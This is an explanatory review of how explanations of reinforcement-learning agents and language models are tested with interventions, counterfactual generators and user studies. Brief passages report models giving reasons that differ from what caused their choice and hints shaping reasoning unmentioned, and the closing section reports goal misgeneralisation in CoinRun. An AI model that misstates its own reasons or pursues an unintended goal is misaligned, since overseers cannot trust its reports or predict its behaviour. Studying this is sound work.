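For the diver, the claim might become that if the diver is salient, the agent has learned to treat divers and enemies alike and so shoots at both equally often. An experimenter could then replace divers with enemies and count the shots.

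### Three classes of intervention

Atrey and colleagues divide interventions on images by what they change. The last column adds examples for the junction robot, which is claimed to go left because the lamp is green.

| Class | What changes | Their example | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Only the pixels | Noise that people can't see but that changes a network's output | Blurring the lamp in the camera image |
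| Semantics-preserving | The pixels and the state of the game, but not the concept of interest | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry | Moving the green lamp along the wall |
| Fat-hand | The pixels, the state and, unintentionally, other relevant concepts | Teleporting the agent to a new position | Turning the lamp red with a switch that also opens the door |

Most saliency methods distort the agent's input, for example by blurring a patch of the image. The blurred patch does not correspond to any state of the game, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the network handles real states.

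A semantics-preserving intervention tests whether something stays the same when the claim implies it should. If the robot responds to the green lamp, it should still go left after someone moves the lamp along the wall. To test whether the colour matters, an experimenter has to change the colour while keeping the parcel and the door the same. The same change could be harmless in one experiment and fat-handed in another, so the experimenter needs to list in advance what has to stay the same.

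### Editing the state of a game

Moving an object in a game, rather than painting over it, requires access to the game's internal state. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari games for training agents, runs the original programs and supplies the screen image or 1,024 bits of memory, without labels showing which bits hold the ball's position.

Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, therefore rewrote some of the games from scratch. In ToyBox, an experimenter can pause a game at any frame, export its state, edit it (for example, by deleting a brick) and resume play. The program draws the new screen from the edited state, so the screen always matches the game's state. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *TOYBOX*, describe ToyBox versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They trained 30 agents per game on both the copies and the originals, and the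 scores were broadly similar in Breakout and Amidar.

Blüml and colleagues later found a way to edit the original games. To make the Pong opponent stand still, they located the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's position with its previous value. Their collection has more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

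### Tunnels, scores and enemies

Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox to test three explanations suggested by saliency maps. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, made maps with a gradient method and two perturbation methods, and measured the average brightness in a box around each object of interest.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. A *tunnel* through the bricks lets the ball reach the space above them, where it quickly destroys many more. Researchers have often described agents as aiming for tunnels. The standard claim is that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to hit the ball there.

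If the tunnel explains the bright region in the saliency map, that region should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. The tunnel became brighter when shifted right and dimmer when shifted left. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the brightness still depended on the tunnel's position. They concluded that the tunnel alone did not explain the bright region in the original map.

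The second study concerned Amidar, in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, earning points for each new segment and avoiding five enemies. The displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. Since the game always unfolds the same way, the agent might have learned to use the score as a guide to how far along its usual route it was. The experimenters changed the display in four ways:

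- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps;
- replacing it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They averaged 50 runs of each. The reward fell by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its original course. They concluded that the maps do not determine how the agent behaves.

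They also describe the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness as insignificant in all but one case, but by their own figures, three of the four correlations for the maps made by masking objects are significant. The correlations are still weak. The largest is 0.27, so one quantity accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. The significance levels also match what one would get by treating 1,000 successive time steps as independent, which overstates the significance.

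The result is stronger evidence against the map than against the claim about the score. Changing the display changed how the agent played, so the agent did depend on the display. It is still unclear whether the agent used the score as a guide or was merely disrupted by unfamiliar numbers.

The third explanation was that nearby enemies are salient because the agent has learned to identify them and so avoids them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the maps made by blurring were somewhat brighter at closer enemies, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or farther away, only one of the five correlations remained significant, at −0.13. So the recorded association was probably not an effect of distance, although the experiment had fewer frames for the other four enemies and could have missed a weak effect.

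### Does a changed map refute a claim about behaviour?

The tunnel experiment measured the brightness of the saliency map, but the claim was about where the agent sends the ball. Atrey and colleagues connect the two by arguing that a trained network no longer changes, so a learned representation should produce similar saliency wherever the object is.

Even for an agent that aims at tunnels, a tunnel does not matter to every decision. When the ball is about to land on the far right, the agent has to get the paddle there whether or not there is a tunnel on the left. Tunnels could therefore appear bright on its map in some positions and dim in others. The changed map refutes the idea that brightness at a tunnel reliably indicates a general ability to recognise tunnels, but not the claim that the agent aims at them. The score experiment also showed that play can change a great deal while the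 map hardly changes.

Foley and colleagues tested directly whether agents seek tunnels. For each brick in turn, they removed all the others in its column, which left a tunnel one brick short of completion. An agent that seeks tunnels should hit the last brick quickly wherever the column is. They ran 30 trials per board and recorded the median time to hit the last brick, which ranged from 17 to 400 time steps. An agent with 50 million steps of training hit the centre column quickly, while one with 10 million tended to hit the ball to the right. Each agent favoured the same places whatever the board looked like, so Foley and colleagues rejected the claim that the agents seek tunnels.

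Poor aim could have contributed to this result. In a separate test, the same agents were slow to hit many bricks that stood alone on the board. The tunnel experiment shows that the agents did not always exploit an available tunnel, but it can't distinguish an agent that ignores tunnels from one that tries to hit them and misses. It also used a different training algorithm from the later saliency study, so it does not show what that study's agent would have done.

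The claim that an agent avoids enemies in Amidar also needs a behavioural test, but placing an enemy next to the player doesn't work. Enemies in the original game seem to follow a fixed timetable, and a moved enemy jumps back to its scheduled place at the next step. Tosch and colleagues therefore replaced the timetable with other rules, including one that makes enemies chase the player whenever they can see it.

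The agent did surprisingly well even when these enemies started close by, because it used a jump button to get past them. Without the button, it died quickly under every rule except the timetable used in its training. Tosch and colleagues took this to suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

Saliency maps can still predict behaviour if researchers measure them systematically. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, averaged maps over many Breakout frames and calculated each object's share of the total saliency. The bricks' share was about 60% for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two related algorithms, and about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. Changing the colour of the bricks reduced the DQN and QR-DQN agents' scores almost to zero during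 training and left the A2C and PPO agents' scores roughly unchanged.

They also changed the colours of the wall and the score display, altering a similar number of pixels, but this did not noticeably affect any algorithm's agents. This control makes it unlikely that the first group failed whenever the screen looked unusual. The comparison covers only four algorithms in one game. It tests the effect of brick colour, so it does not show that any agent looks for tunnels.

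### When the altered state is new to the agent

An agent may also fail after an intervention because its training included nothing like the altered state. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Amidar and then started a game with one of the 88 line segments already filled in. This brings the player closer to completing the level, but the agent's reward fell by about 90%. The altered start was an unreachable state, meaning that no sequence of moves in the normal game can produce it.

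Moving the player's starting position had a similar effect, so the result does not show that the agent relied on that particular segment. In both cases the agent mostly stood still, sometimes without completing a single segment. Filling in segments did not make the game much harder, since an agent trained on such boards earned 77% as much as the original agent did on the normal board.

Unfamiliar states do not always cause failure, so researchers need to test whether an agent can handle them. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 different angles, and the agent coped with most of them, including some it might never have seen. It scored nothing when the ball moved horizontally, because the ball then never reaches the paddle or the bricks. In Amidar, Witty and colleagues found that agents whose training games began with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much in the altered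 states.

Whether a failure counts against an explanation depends on the explanation's scope. "The agent has learned to aim at tunnels" implies that the agent will also aim at tunnels in new places, so failures there count against it. "In ordinary games, the agent usually clears the centre column first" covers only ordinary games, so an experiment with a board that could never occur in one doesn't test it.

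In either case, it is true that the agent would have stood still if the segment had been filled in. But this counterfactual describes the policy in a state outside its training and is a poor explanation of why the agent moves in an ordinary game.

### Testing explanations by editing prompts

Experiments of this kind can be much larger with language models, because editing a prompt is easier than rebuilding a game. Karvonen and colleagues let an AI model investigate odd behaviour in other models, and also used its experiments to test how well anyone can predict the results.

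In the case of the misleading parameter names, the model had to explain a function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it gave the wrong range in 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. Removing all the surrounding code left the error about as common as before, so the rest of the program was not responsible.

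In the test, a *counterfactual claim* is a claim that a given edit would change how often a given behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they left out claims where the change fell between those values.

The gap between 15 and 50 points reduces errors from chance. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, and rates near one half, the measured change has a standard error of about 13 points. An edit with a true effect of exactly 30 points would therefore measure 50 or more about 5% of the time and 15 or less about 11% of the time.

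The gap also means that a claim labelled "false" may concern an edit with a real effect of 10 points. A behaviour that occurs in 30% of responses can't drop by 50 points, so even an edit that eliminates it could not yield a claim labelled "true". Karvonen and colleagues would like to cover rarer behaviours in future, which would take more responses per prompt.

For three models and two sources of prompts, 5,030 investigations produced 15,893 claims. An investigation cost about $2. The researchers then applied three filters:

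- They removed claims with a vague mechanism, such as a story whose hero changes from Sarah to Anna after any small edit.
- They had an AI agent carry out each edit again from a short description, and kept the claim only if the result was the same.
- They removed edits that had changed more than one thing, which are fat-hand interventions in the terms of Atrey and colleagues.

After filtering and balancing, 5,643 claims remained. Other AI models then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. On the 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, three leading models scored between 0.79 and 0.82, where the score is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly classified 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones, so even a strong model that judges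 causal claims about a model's behaviour by their plausibility is wrong about a quarter of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to judge claims about themselves, and these did about as well as Opus. But a different model trained on the same claims did equally well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. In one example, a model choosing from a list of television shows picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

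The experiments rely on prompt edits, and it can be hard to know what any prompt edit has changed. *Why did my model do that* reports this problem, even though such edits were by far its most effective way to check hypotheses about a model's motives. Renaming a parameter changes one visible thing, but rewriting a scenario to remove its ethical content may also make it shorter, duller or more obviously a test.

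### From one response to a long run

Some of this method carries over to agents that act over many steps. An experimenter can still define the behaviour beforehand, edit one thing, repeat the run many times and require a minimum change. Repetition matters even more for agents that reason at length before they act. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that a single sampled chain of reasoning is not enough to explain a model, and that researchers should study the distribution of chains.

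An experimenter can also make the edit in the middle of a run. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with agents that search for documents. It deletes one of the ten documents returned at some step, keeps the logged history up to that point, and replays the rest, so the history before the edit is identical in both runs. However, the deletion also moves every document below the deleted one up a place. If the agent is sensitive to position, replacing the document with an irrelevant one would be a useful comparison.

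The prompt-editing results show how often the model would make the error with different parameter names, but not whether one particular response would have been correct. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) gives a way to address the second question for an agent that controls equipment. The method saves the random numbers behind the language model's choice of words, using the Gumbel-Max model, and reuses them with the edited prompt. It has to infer the random inputs from the outside world, which are not recorded.

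Other difficulties arise because an agent changes its surroundings. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) points out that a text log is not enough to restore a situation involving hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed. Replaying a booking agent from step 12, for example, requires a snapshot of the booking site at that step.

The effect of an early cause can also persist after the cause is removed. *Thought Branches* reports that hints in a prompt can gradually influence a model's reasoning without the model mentioning them, and that this influence continues after the hint is removed. So if deleting a suspected cause at step 20 changes nothing, it may still have had an effect at step 3.

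*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports several of these problems with agents that operate web pages and sometimes try to click on elements that do not exist. The researchers tried to provoke this error by removing the correct element from the list of available actions. The error followed in only 38% of cases, and the run diverged from the original within one step. In other trials, they corrupted an element in the list, but the agent still chose it because it also appeared in the agent's history. The edit had therefore not removed the information it was meant to remove. The researchers conclude that clean counterfactuals are rarely possible in realistic settings of this kind.

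### Checks for a reported intervention

1. **Compare the measurement with the claim.** If the claim is about an action, look for a count of actions. A brighter map, a lower score or a different explanation from the model is indirect evidence.
2. **List everything the edit changed.** Include position, length and order. For each item, ask whether it could have produced the result by itself.
3. **Look for proof that the edit took effect.** The report should show that the altered feature stayed altered for as long as the test lasted, and that the agent had no other source for the same information.
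4. **Look for a control edit.** It should be about as large and as unusual as the main one but irrelevant to the explanation. If it has the same effect, the agent may just be fragile.
5. **Ask who else can handle the altered situation.** If people, or agents trained on it, also do badly, the task has become harder and the drop says little about the original agent's reasons.
6. **Find out how much unedited reruns differ from each other.** Without that figure, there is no way to tell the effect of the edit from chance.
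7. **Check the threshold and the discarded cases.** "No effect" may mean "less than 15 points", and an accuracy figure may leave out all the borderline cases.
8. **Check when the edit happened.** A late edit tests whether the agent still needs the cause at that point, and an early one also tests everything that followed from it.

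## How are counterfactual explanations computed, and do they help people understand agents?

In most of the experiments so far, a person or a language model thought of each change to test. Other researchers have written programs that search for changes. These programs differ in what they require, such as recorded games or a simulator, and in which definition of a counterfactual explanation their results satisfy.

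### Generating an altered image

Wachter and colleagues found that the closest image that changes a network's output may look identical to the original. For agents that play from images, researchers therefore train a second network to generate a realistic alternative image.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest method of this kind, *counterfactual state explanations* (CSE), by Olson and colleagues. An encoder network compresses a game frame into a short code, and a generator network rebuilds the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities. During training, a third network learns to predict the agent's action from the code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. The code should then contain everything in the frame except what reveals the action. To get a counterfactual, the program keeps the code, replaces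 the action probabilities and has the generator redraw the frame. However, the generator's training does not check whether the agent would take the new action in response to the new frame.

Huber and colleagues instead treat the problem as image translation, like turning a horse into a zebra while leaving the background alone. All the frames in which the agent goes left form one group, all those in which it goes right form another, and so on. A generator G takes a frame s and a target action a′ and returns a new frame. A discriminator D learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action in a frame. Averaged over the training frames, the generator minimises

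realism loss − λ₁ · log D(a′ | G(s, a′)) + λ₂ · |s − G(G(s, a′), a)|.

The first term is high when D classifies the frame as generated. The second is high when D assigns a low probability to the agent taking action a′ in that frame. To compute the third, the generator translates the new frame back to the original action a, and the result is compared with the original frame. The third term discourages irrelevant changes, but it doesn't directly measure how far the counterfactual is from the original.

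The method needs only recorded frames labelled with the agent's actions. The agent acted at random 20% of the time so that the frames would vary. Frames with random actions were then discarded, duplicates were removed, and each action was given the same number of frames. Without this preparation, the share of generated frames that made one Pac-Man agent choose the target action fell from 59% to 45%.

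Across five agents in two games, that share was between 46% and 70%, compared with 17% to 28% for CSE. The generator often fails because it learns from the discriminator's predictions about the agent, not from the agent itself. A generated frame is therefore only a candidate explanation until someone tests it on the agent. These agents take the last four frames as input, but the researchers gave them four copies of the generated frame, so the test shows only what the agent does when nothing on the screen is moving.

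### A nearby state that the robot can never reach

A state can also look realistic but be impossible. In an invented example, a corridor has cells 0, 1 and 2, with a key in cell 0 and a locked door to the right of cell 2. The robot is in cell 2 without the key, so it goes left to fetch it. Someone asks why it did not go right.

The robot goes right if the door is open, or if it has the key and has not yet reached the door. Only the key opens the door, and the robot never puts the key down. Let the distance between two states be the number of cells between the robot's positions, plus 1 if the key differs and 1 if the door differs. Four of the states in which the robot would go right are:

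| State | Distance by features | Actions needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key, door open | 1 | Impossible |
| Cell 1, key, door closed | 2 | 4 |
| Cell 2, key, door open | 2 | 6 |
| Cell 0, key, door closed | 3 | 3 |

A search for the most similar state returns the top row, giving the explanation that the robot would have gone right if the door had been open. This explanation is true of the rule, but that state can never occur. A search for the state that takes the fewest actions to reach returns the bottom row, giving the explanation that the robot will go right once it has fetched the key.

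However, the reachable state differs from the actual one in both the robot's position and whether it has the key, so it does not show which difference changes the action. To find out, an analyst would also have to look at what the robot does in cell 0 without the key.

### Searching the states an agent can reach

Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, sets out five requirements for a counterfactual state:

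- **Validity:** it produces the desired outcome.
- **Reachability:** actions lead to it from the current state or from a state in the agent's recent past.
- **Recency:** it takes few steps to reach.
- **Plausibility:** the agent's own policy is likely to lead there.
- **Certainty of outcome:** it produces the outcome with high probability despite chance events.

The thesis illustrates plausibility with a farming program that avoids pesticides. Telling a farmer that more pesticide would have raised the yield would mislead them about how the program makes decisions, even if it were true. Gajcin drops the requirement that features be similar. The thesis also drops the requirement that a user be able to make the change, because a change in the weather can help explain an agent's action. A separate requirement to respect cause and effect is also unnecessary, because any state the agent can reach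 already obeys the rules of its environment.

*RACCER*, by Gajcin and Dusparic, turns most of these requirements into numbers. It needs the state to be explained, a target action a′, a way to query the agent, and an environment in which it can try out actions. For a sequence of actions A that leads from the current state to a new one, it computes:

- **Temporal distance** (originally called reachability): the number of actions in A.
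- **Fidelity:** 1 minus the product of the probabilities of the actions in A. The program derives these from the agent's *Q-values*, its estimates of the long-term reward of each action.
- **Stochastic certainty:** 1 minus the share of simulated repetitions of A after which the agent chooses a′.

Lower values are better for all three, despite the last two names. The program minimises a weighted sum of them. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current state, and in each round it extends a branch that looks promising or that it has rarely tried. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent does not choose a′ and returns the remaining state with the lowest sum.

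In the corridor example, suppose each action on the way to the key has probability 0.9 and the robot fails to grip the key in one repetition out of ten. For cell 0, the length is 3 actions out of a permitted maximum of 20, which gives 3/20 = 0.15. Fidelity is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27 and stochastic certainty is 0.10. With equal weights, the total is 0.15 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.52. For cell 1 with the key, the total is 0.20 + 0.34 + 0.10 = 0.64, so the program selects cell 0, which has the lower total.

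The example also shows two weaknesses of these measures. First, every additional action lowers the product of probabilities, so path length is counted twice. Second, the robot was about to take the path to the key anyway, so the result is more a forecast than a counterfactual. This happens whenever the robot's policy and its environment are both predictable and the path follows the policy exactly.

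A later version, RACCER-Rewind, starts from an earlier state and looks for other actions that would have led to a different decision now. RACCER-Advance still looks forward. Both replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates action sequences and favours those that no other sequence beats overall.

Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic adapted the same algorithm to search for "even if" explanations. Their program, SGRL, also comes in Rewind and Advance versions.

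In a small grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon, the agent took the target action in all of RACCER's counterfactuals, compared with 58% of GANterfactual-RL's. RACCER found a counterfactual for only 75% of the queries, but in 80 of its 123 failures a well-trained agent would never take the target action. Its large advantage in reachability is partly due to the scoring, because any state the researchers could not find within 20 steps received the worst possible score.

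*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, a newer study, compares GANterfactual-RL with three versions of RACCER on a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations. The researchers adapted GANterfactual-RL to data without images. It took about 16 hours to train and then produced each explanation in under a millisecond, but 18% of the states it generated were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The RACCER versions needed no training and produced no impossible states, but took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation.

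All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states, partly because any different action counted. An action consists of a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so sending six bikes instead of five would have been enough, although few users would regard that as a different decision.

### Changing amounts instead of choices

Saulières counts six works that explain an agent by comparing its run with an altered run, usually by their rewards. Limiting the number of changed actions to k suits an agent with a few distinct options, but not one that chooses amounts, such as insulin doses, because the best alternative may change every dose slightly.

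Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure how much each action changes. Given a recorded run with actions aᵢ, they look for a run from the same starting state that earns a higher total reward and minimises

D = Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ),

where the small constant δ prevents division by zero. The changes are relative, so raising a dose from 0.10 to 0.11 units costs about 0.1, while raising one from 0.02 to 0.03 costs about 0.5. If δ is very small, it is extremely expensive to change a dose of zero.

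The method does not assume that the transition probabilities are known, so it cannot calculate the best run directly. Instead, it trains a new policy to maximise the expected value of G − λD, where G is the total reward, D measures the size of the changes and λ sets their weight. It trains the policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and subtracts λD from the reward at the last step of each run. The trained policy can propose alternatives for many recorded runs. A user can also fix the action in certain states, such as 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and the program optimises only the other actions. For one recorded hour of a simulated patient, an alternative that followed this rule raised the reward from 12.8 to 13.7, with D = 1.13.

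The new runs do not reuse the chance events of the recorded run, so a better result could be luck. One test with a simulated moon lander counted a recorded run as improved if at least one of several attempts did better. The method improved on 81% of the recorded runs, but rerunning the original policy unchanged improved on 61%. In Pearl's terms, the method supports a claim about what the new policy tends to achieve, not about what would have happened in the recorded run. Like alternative plans, it explains the outcome but not why the agent chose its actions.

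Dong adds in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that the method applies the penalty to the whole run, which may give too little guidance when runs are long or need fine control.

### Questioning a simulator

Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, have a language model choose the changes. Their system, AXIS, needs a simulator and policies for all the agents in it. A user asks a question such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The language model receives a description of the situation and can then send the simulator four commands:

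- **REMOVE** takes an agent out of the scene.
- **ADD** puts in a new agent with a given start and goal.
- **WHATIF** makes an agent perform a given manoeuvre, such as a turn, from a given time.
- **WHAT** looks up what an agent was doing at a given time.

After a change, the simulation continues and the other agents can react. The language model drafts an explanation from the result and chooses another command, repeating this for up to ten rounds before writing a final answer. In one model's simulations of the lane-change case, vehicle 0 stayed in its lane both when vehicle 1 did not merge and when vehicle 1 was absent.

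These are the kind of interventions an experimenter would make, but the system does not search for the smallest one. The simulator tests only the commands, so the final text may include claims that the simulations don't support.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) covers questions about how an agent would fare if it behaved in a different manner. A language model translates the user's description into a numerical change to the actions, such as

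new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α · (old actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁).

With α between 0 and 1, the new action moves only part of the way to the old one at each step, so the agent acts less abruptly.

### A causal graph of the task

An older method relies on a causal graph that a person draws, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls an *action influence model*. The nodes are task variables, and each arrow belongs to an action. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, building supply depots increases the number of depots, which affects army size and in turn how much of the enemy's force the agent destroys. While the agent trains, the program estimates an equation for each effect from the agent's experience.

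Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it did not build barracks. The program follows the arrows from both actions to the final rewards and keeps only what differs between them. In the published example, the agent had one depot, while the program's conditions for building barracks included having three depots. The program answered that building depots was more desirable because the agent needed more of them to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

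This counterfactual is about the model of the task. The program never gives the agent's policy a state with three depots to see whether the agent would build barracks. As an indirect check, Madumal and colleagues used their models to predict agents' next actions. With the simplest type of equation, accuracy ranged from 57% in a walking task to 95% in StarCraft.

### Four user studies

A study of explanations can measure how satisfied people are with them, how well people can predict the agent's behavior after seeing them, or whether they correctly describe the agent's behavior. Researchers need participants for the first two measures but can test the third on the agent alone.

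Four studies published between 2020 and 2024 tested these methods on people:

| Study | Groups | Task | Average result, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Short causal explanations, detailed causal explanations, lists of relevant variables, no explanation (30 people each) | Predict the agent's next action in 8 StarCraft clips | 10.90, 10.20, 8.97 and 8.53 points out of 16 |
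| Huber and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL (23), CSE (28), no explanation (30) | Name the object that matters most to each of 3 Pac-Man agents | 1.65, 1.18 and 0.80 points out of 3 |
| *RACCER* | RACCER (63), GANterfactual-RL (58) | Predict the actions of 2 grid-world agents in 10 states each | 76.2% and 70.9% correct |
| Gajcin and colleagues | SGRL-Advance, SGRL-Rewind, a method made for classifiers (90 in all) | Predict a grid-world agent's actions | 77.6%, 75.0% and 68.6% correct |

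### Did people predict the agent better?

The best evidence that explanations help comes from the StarCraft study. Short causal explanations raised the average score by 2.40 points compared with no explanation (95% interval 0.53 to 4.27), or from about 4.2 to 5.5 correct predictions out of 8. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the effect is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. Scores with detailed explanations did not differ significantly from scores with no explanation.

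In the Pac-Man study, the *rank-biserial correlation* between GANterfactual-RL and no explanation was 0.48. Across all possible pairs of one participant from each group, the share in which the person with explanations scored higher was 48 percentage points larger than the share in which that person scored lower. The correlation between GANterfactual-RL and CSE was 0.28.

However, Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the GANterfactual-RL group and none from the group without explanations. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual, which could apply only to people who were shown them. Removing inattentive people from one group but not the other could account for part of the difference.

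Participants gave about one more correct answer in 20 with RACCER's explanations than with GANterfactual-RL's. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0185, one-sided test), but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that either kind was better than none.

SGRL's best version had a larger lead, 9 percentage points, but it was not statistically significant. The study divided 90 people into three groups, each about half the size of those in the RACCER study, so the result is only weak evidence that "even if" explanations make no difference. The study also had no group without explanations.

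Knowing more about an agent did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which Pac-Man agent should play for them to score more points or survive longer, and found no significant differences between the groups. They suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game, since an agent that survives longer does not always score more. In the RACCER study, participants had to pick the cheaper or the faster of two agents. Those who saw RACCER's explanations were right 53% of the time and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's were right 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

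### Did people like the explanations?

The GANterfactual-RL group understood the agents best but was no more satisfied than the other groups. On a five-point scale, Pac-Man participants without explanations rated their satisfaction with what they saw at 3.77, compared with 3.20 for those who saw CSE images. Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated images.

In the StarCraft study, people rated the short causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of relevant variables, but did not trust the agent significantly more. In the RACCER study, people found RACCER's explanations more useful, detailed and complete than those of GANterfactual-RL, but not significantly more trustworthy.

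The published study of SGRL reports that all the ratings were above 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, and that the three methods did not differ significantly. Gajcin describes the ratings for SGRL as high, but these results are not enough to show that people liked the explanations.

More recent work has questioned whether people prefer the closest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people compared explanations of a classifier's decisions. They preferred the explanation closest in features in 64% of cases. In a second study, 41 people considered credit applications. The researchers then built a model of how people choose, which predicted the preferred explanation 84% of the time. The model weighs changes differently for each person, so using a single distance measure for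 all users may be a mistake. Neither study involved agents that act over time, and the explanation a person prefers may not be the one that helps them most.

### Were the explanations true?

For the three Pac-Man agents, between 46% and 59% of GANterfactual-RL's images led the agent to take the target action. Participants saw that action written above each image, so if the study's images were typical, about half of the labels were wrong. Yet the participants got better at identifying what mattered to the agents. Their improvement doesn't show that any particular explanation was true, because an image in which a ghost has moved can draw attention to ghosts even if the agent would not have changed direction.

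The same point complicates the RACCER result. In tests on that grid world, all of RACCER's counterfactuals were valid, but only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's were. Participants may have predicted the agent's behavior better with RACCER because they saw fewer false explanations, rather than because the states were reachable. Researchers could separate these two causes by checking every counterfactual on the agent and showing participants only the valid ones.

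### Replacing participants with a language model

User studies remain rare. According to a 2023 survey cited in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), only 7% of papers that propose a way to generate counterfactual explanations test it on users. The bike-sharing comparison also had no participants, which the paper lists as a limitation.

To evaluate AXIS, Gyevnár and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Five other models explained ten driving scenarios, with and without access to the simulator. The judge rated these explanations, compared them with the researchers' own, and tried to use them to predict the vehicle's goal and next action.

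Access to the simulator raised the correctness score for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Its effect on predictions was less consistent. With GPT-4.1's explanations, the judge identified the right goal 73% of the time, up from 59% without the simulator. This is probably a rise from 13 correct answers to 16, since all the reported accuracies for the five models fit a total of 22 questions. Accuracy in predicting the next action rose for two models and fell for three.

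The comparison also favours AXIS. Its explanations went through several drafts, and the researchers reported the draft that the judge scored highest for quality and correctness combined, while the models without the simulator had only one attempt. AXIS would likely score somewhat higher even if the simulator contributed nothing.

The judge also often marked explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances, though the researchers think people might find these details superfluous. The researchers plan to compare the judge's scores with those of human participants.

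## Can counterfactuals show what goal an agent pursues?

When the lamp is red and the door is open, the junction robot goes to whichever side the parcel is on, as if seeking it. In these conditions, "It would have gone the other way had the parcel been on the other side" is true. But this doesn't show that the robot's goal is to reach the parcel, because when the lamp is green and the parcel is on the right, the robot goes left.

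Moving an object supports the claim that an agent's goal is to reach it only if the agent then goes to the object's new position, by whatever route is open, under varied conditions. The agent must also still be able to act competently in the altered situation, because a confused agent acts differently too. If another goal would lead to the same actions, the test can't tell the two goals apart.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

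In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents that kept their skills in changed environments but used them to pursue something other than the reward. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

One of their environments was the video game CoinRun. The agent starts on the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

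| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall (training) | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Ran to the end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Usually ran to the end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Keeps going | Passed through all 114 times it got there |

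In the training levels, all three goals predict the same actions, much as the floor and the pill did in the grass-sand maze. Moving the coin distinguishes the goal of reaching the coin from the other two, and the permeable wall distinguishes reaching the wall from moving right.

The answer also depends on which part of the agent one examines. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent using an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The actor still moved the agent through the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong action.

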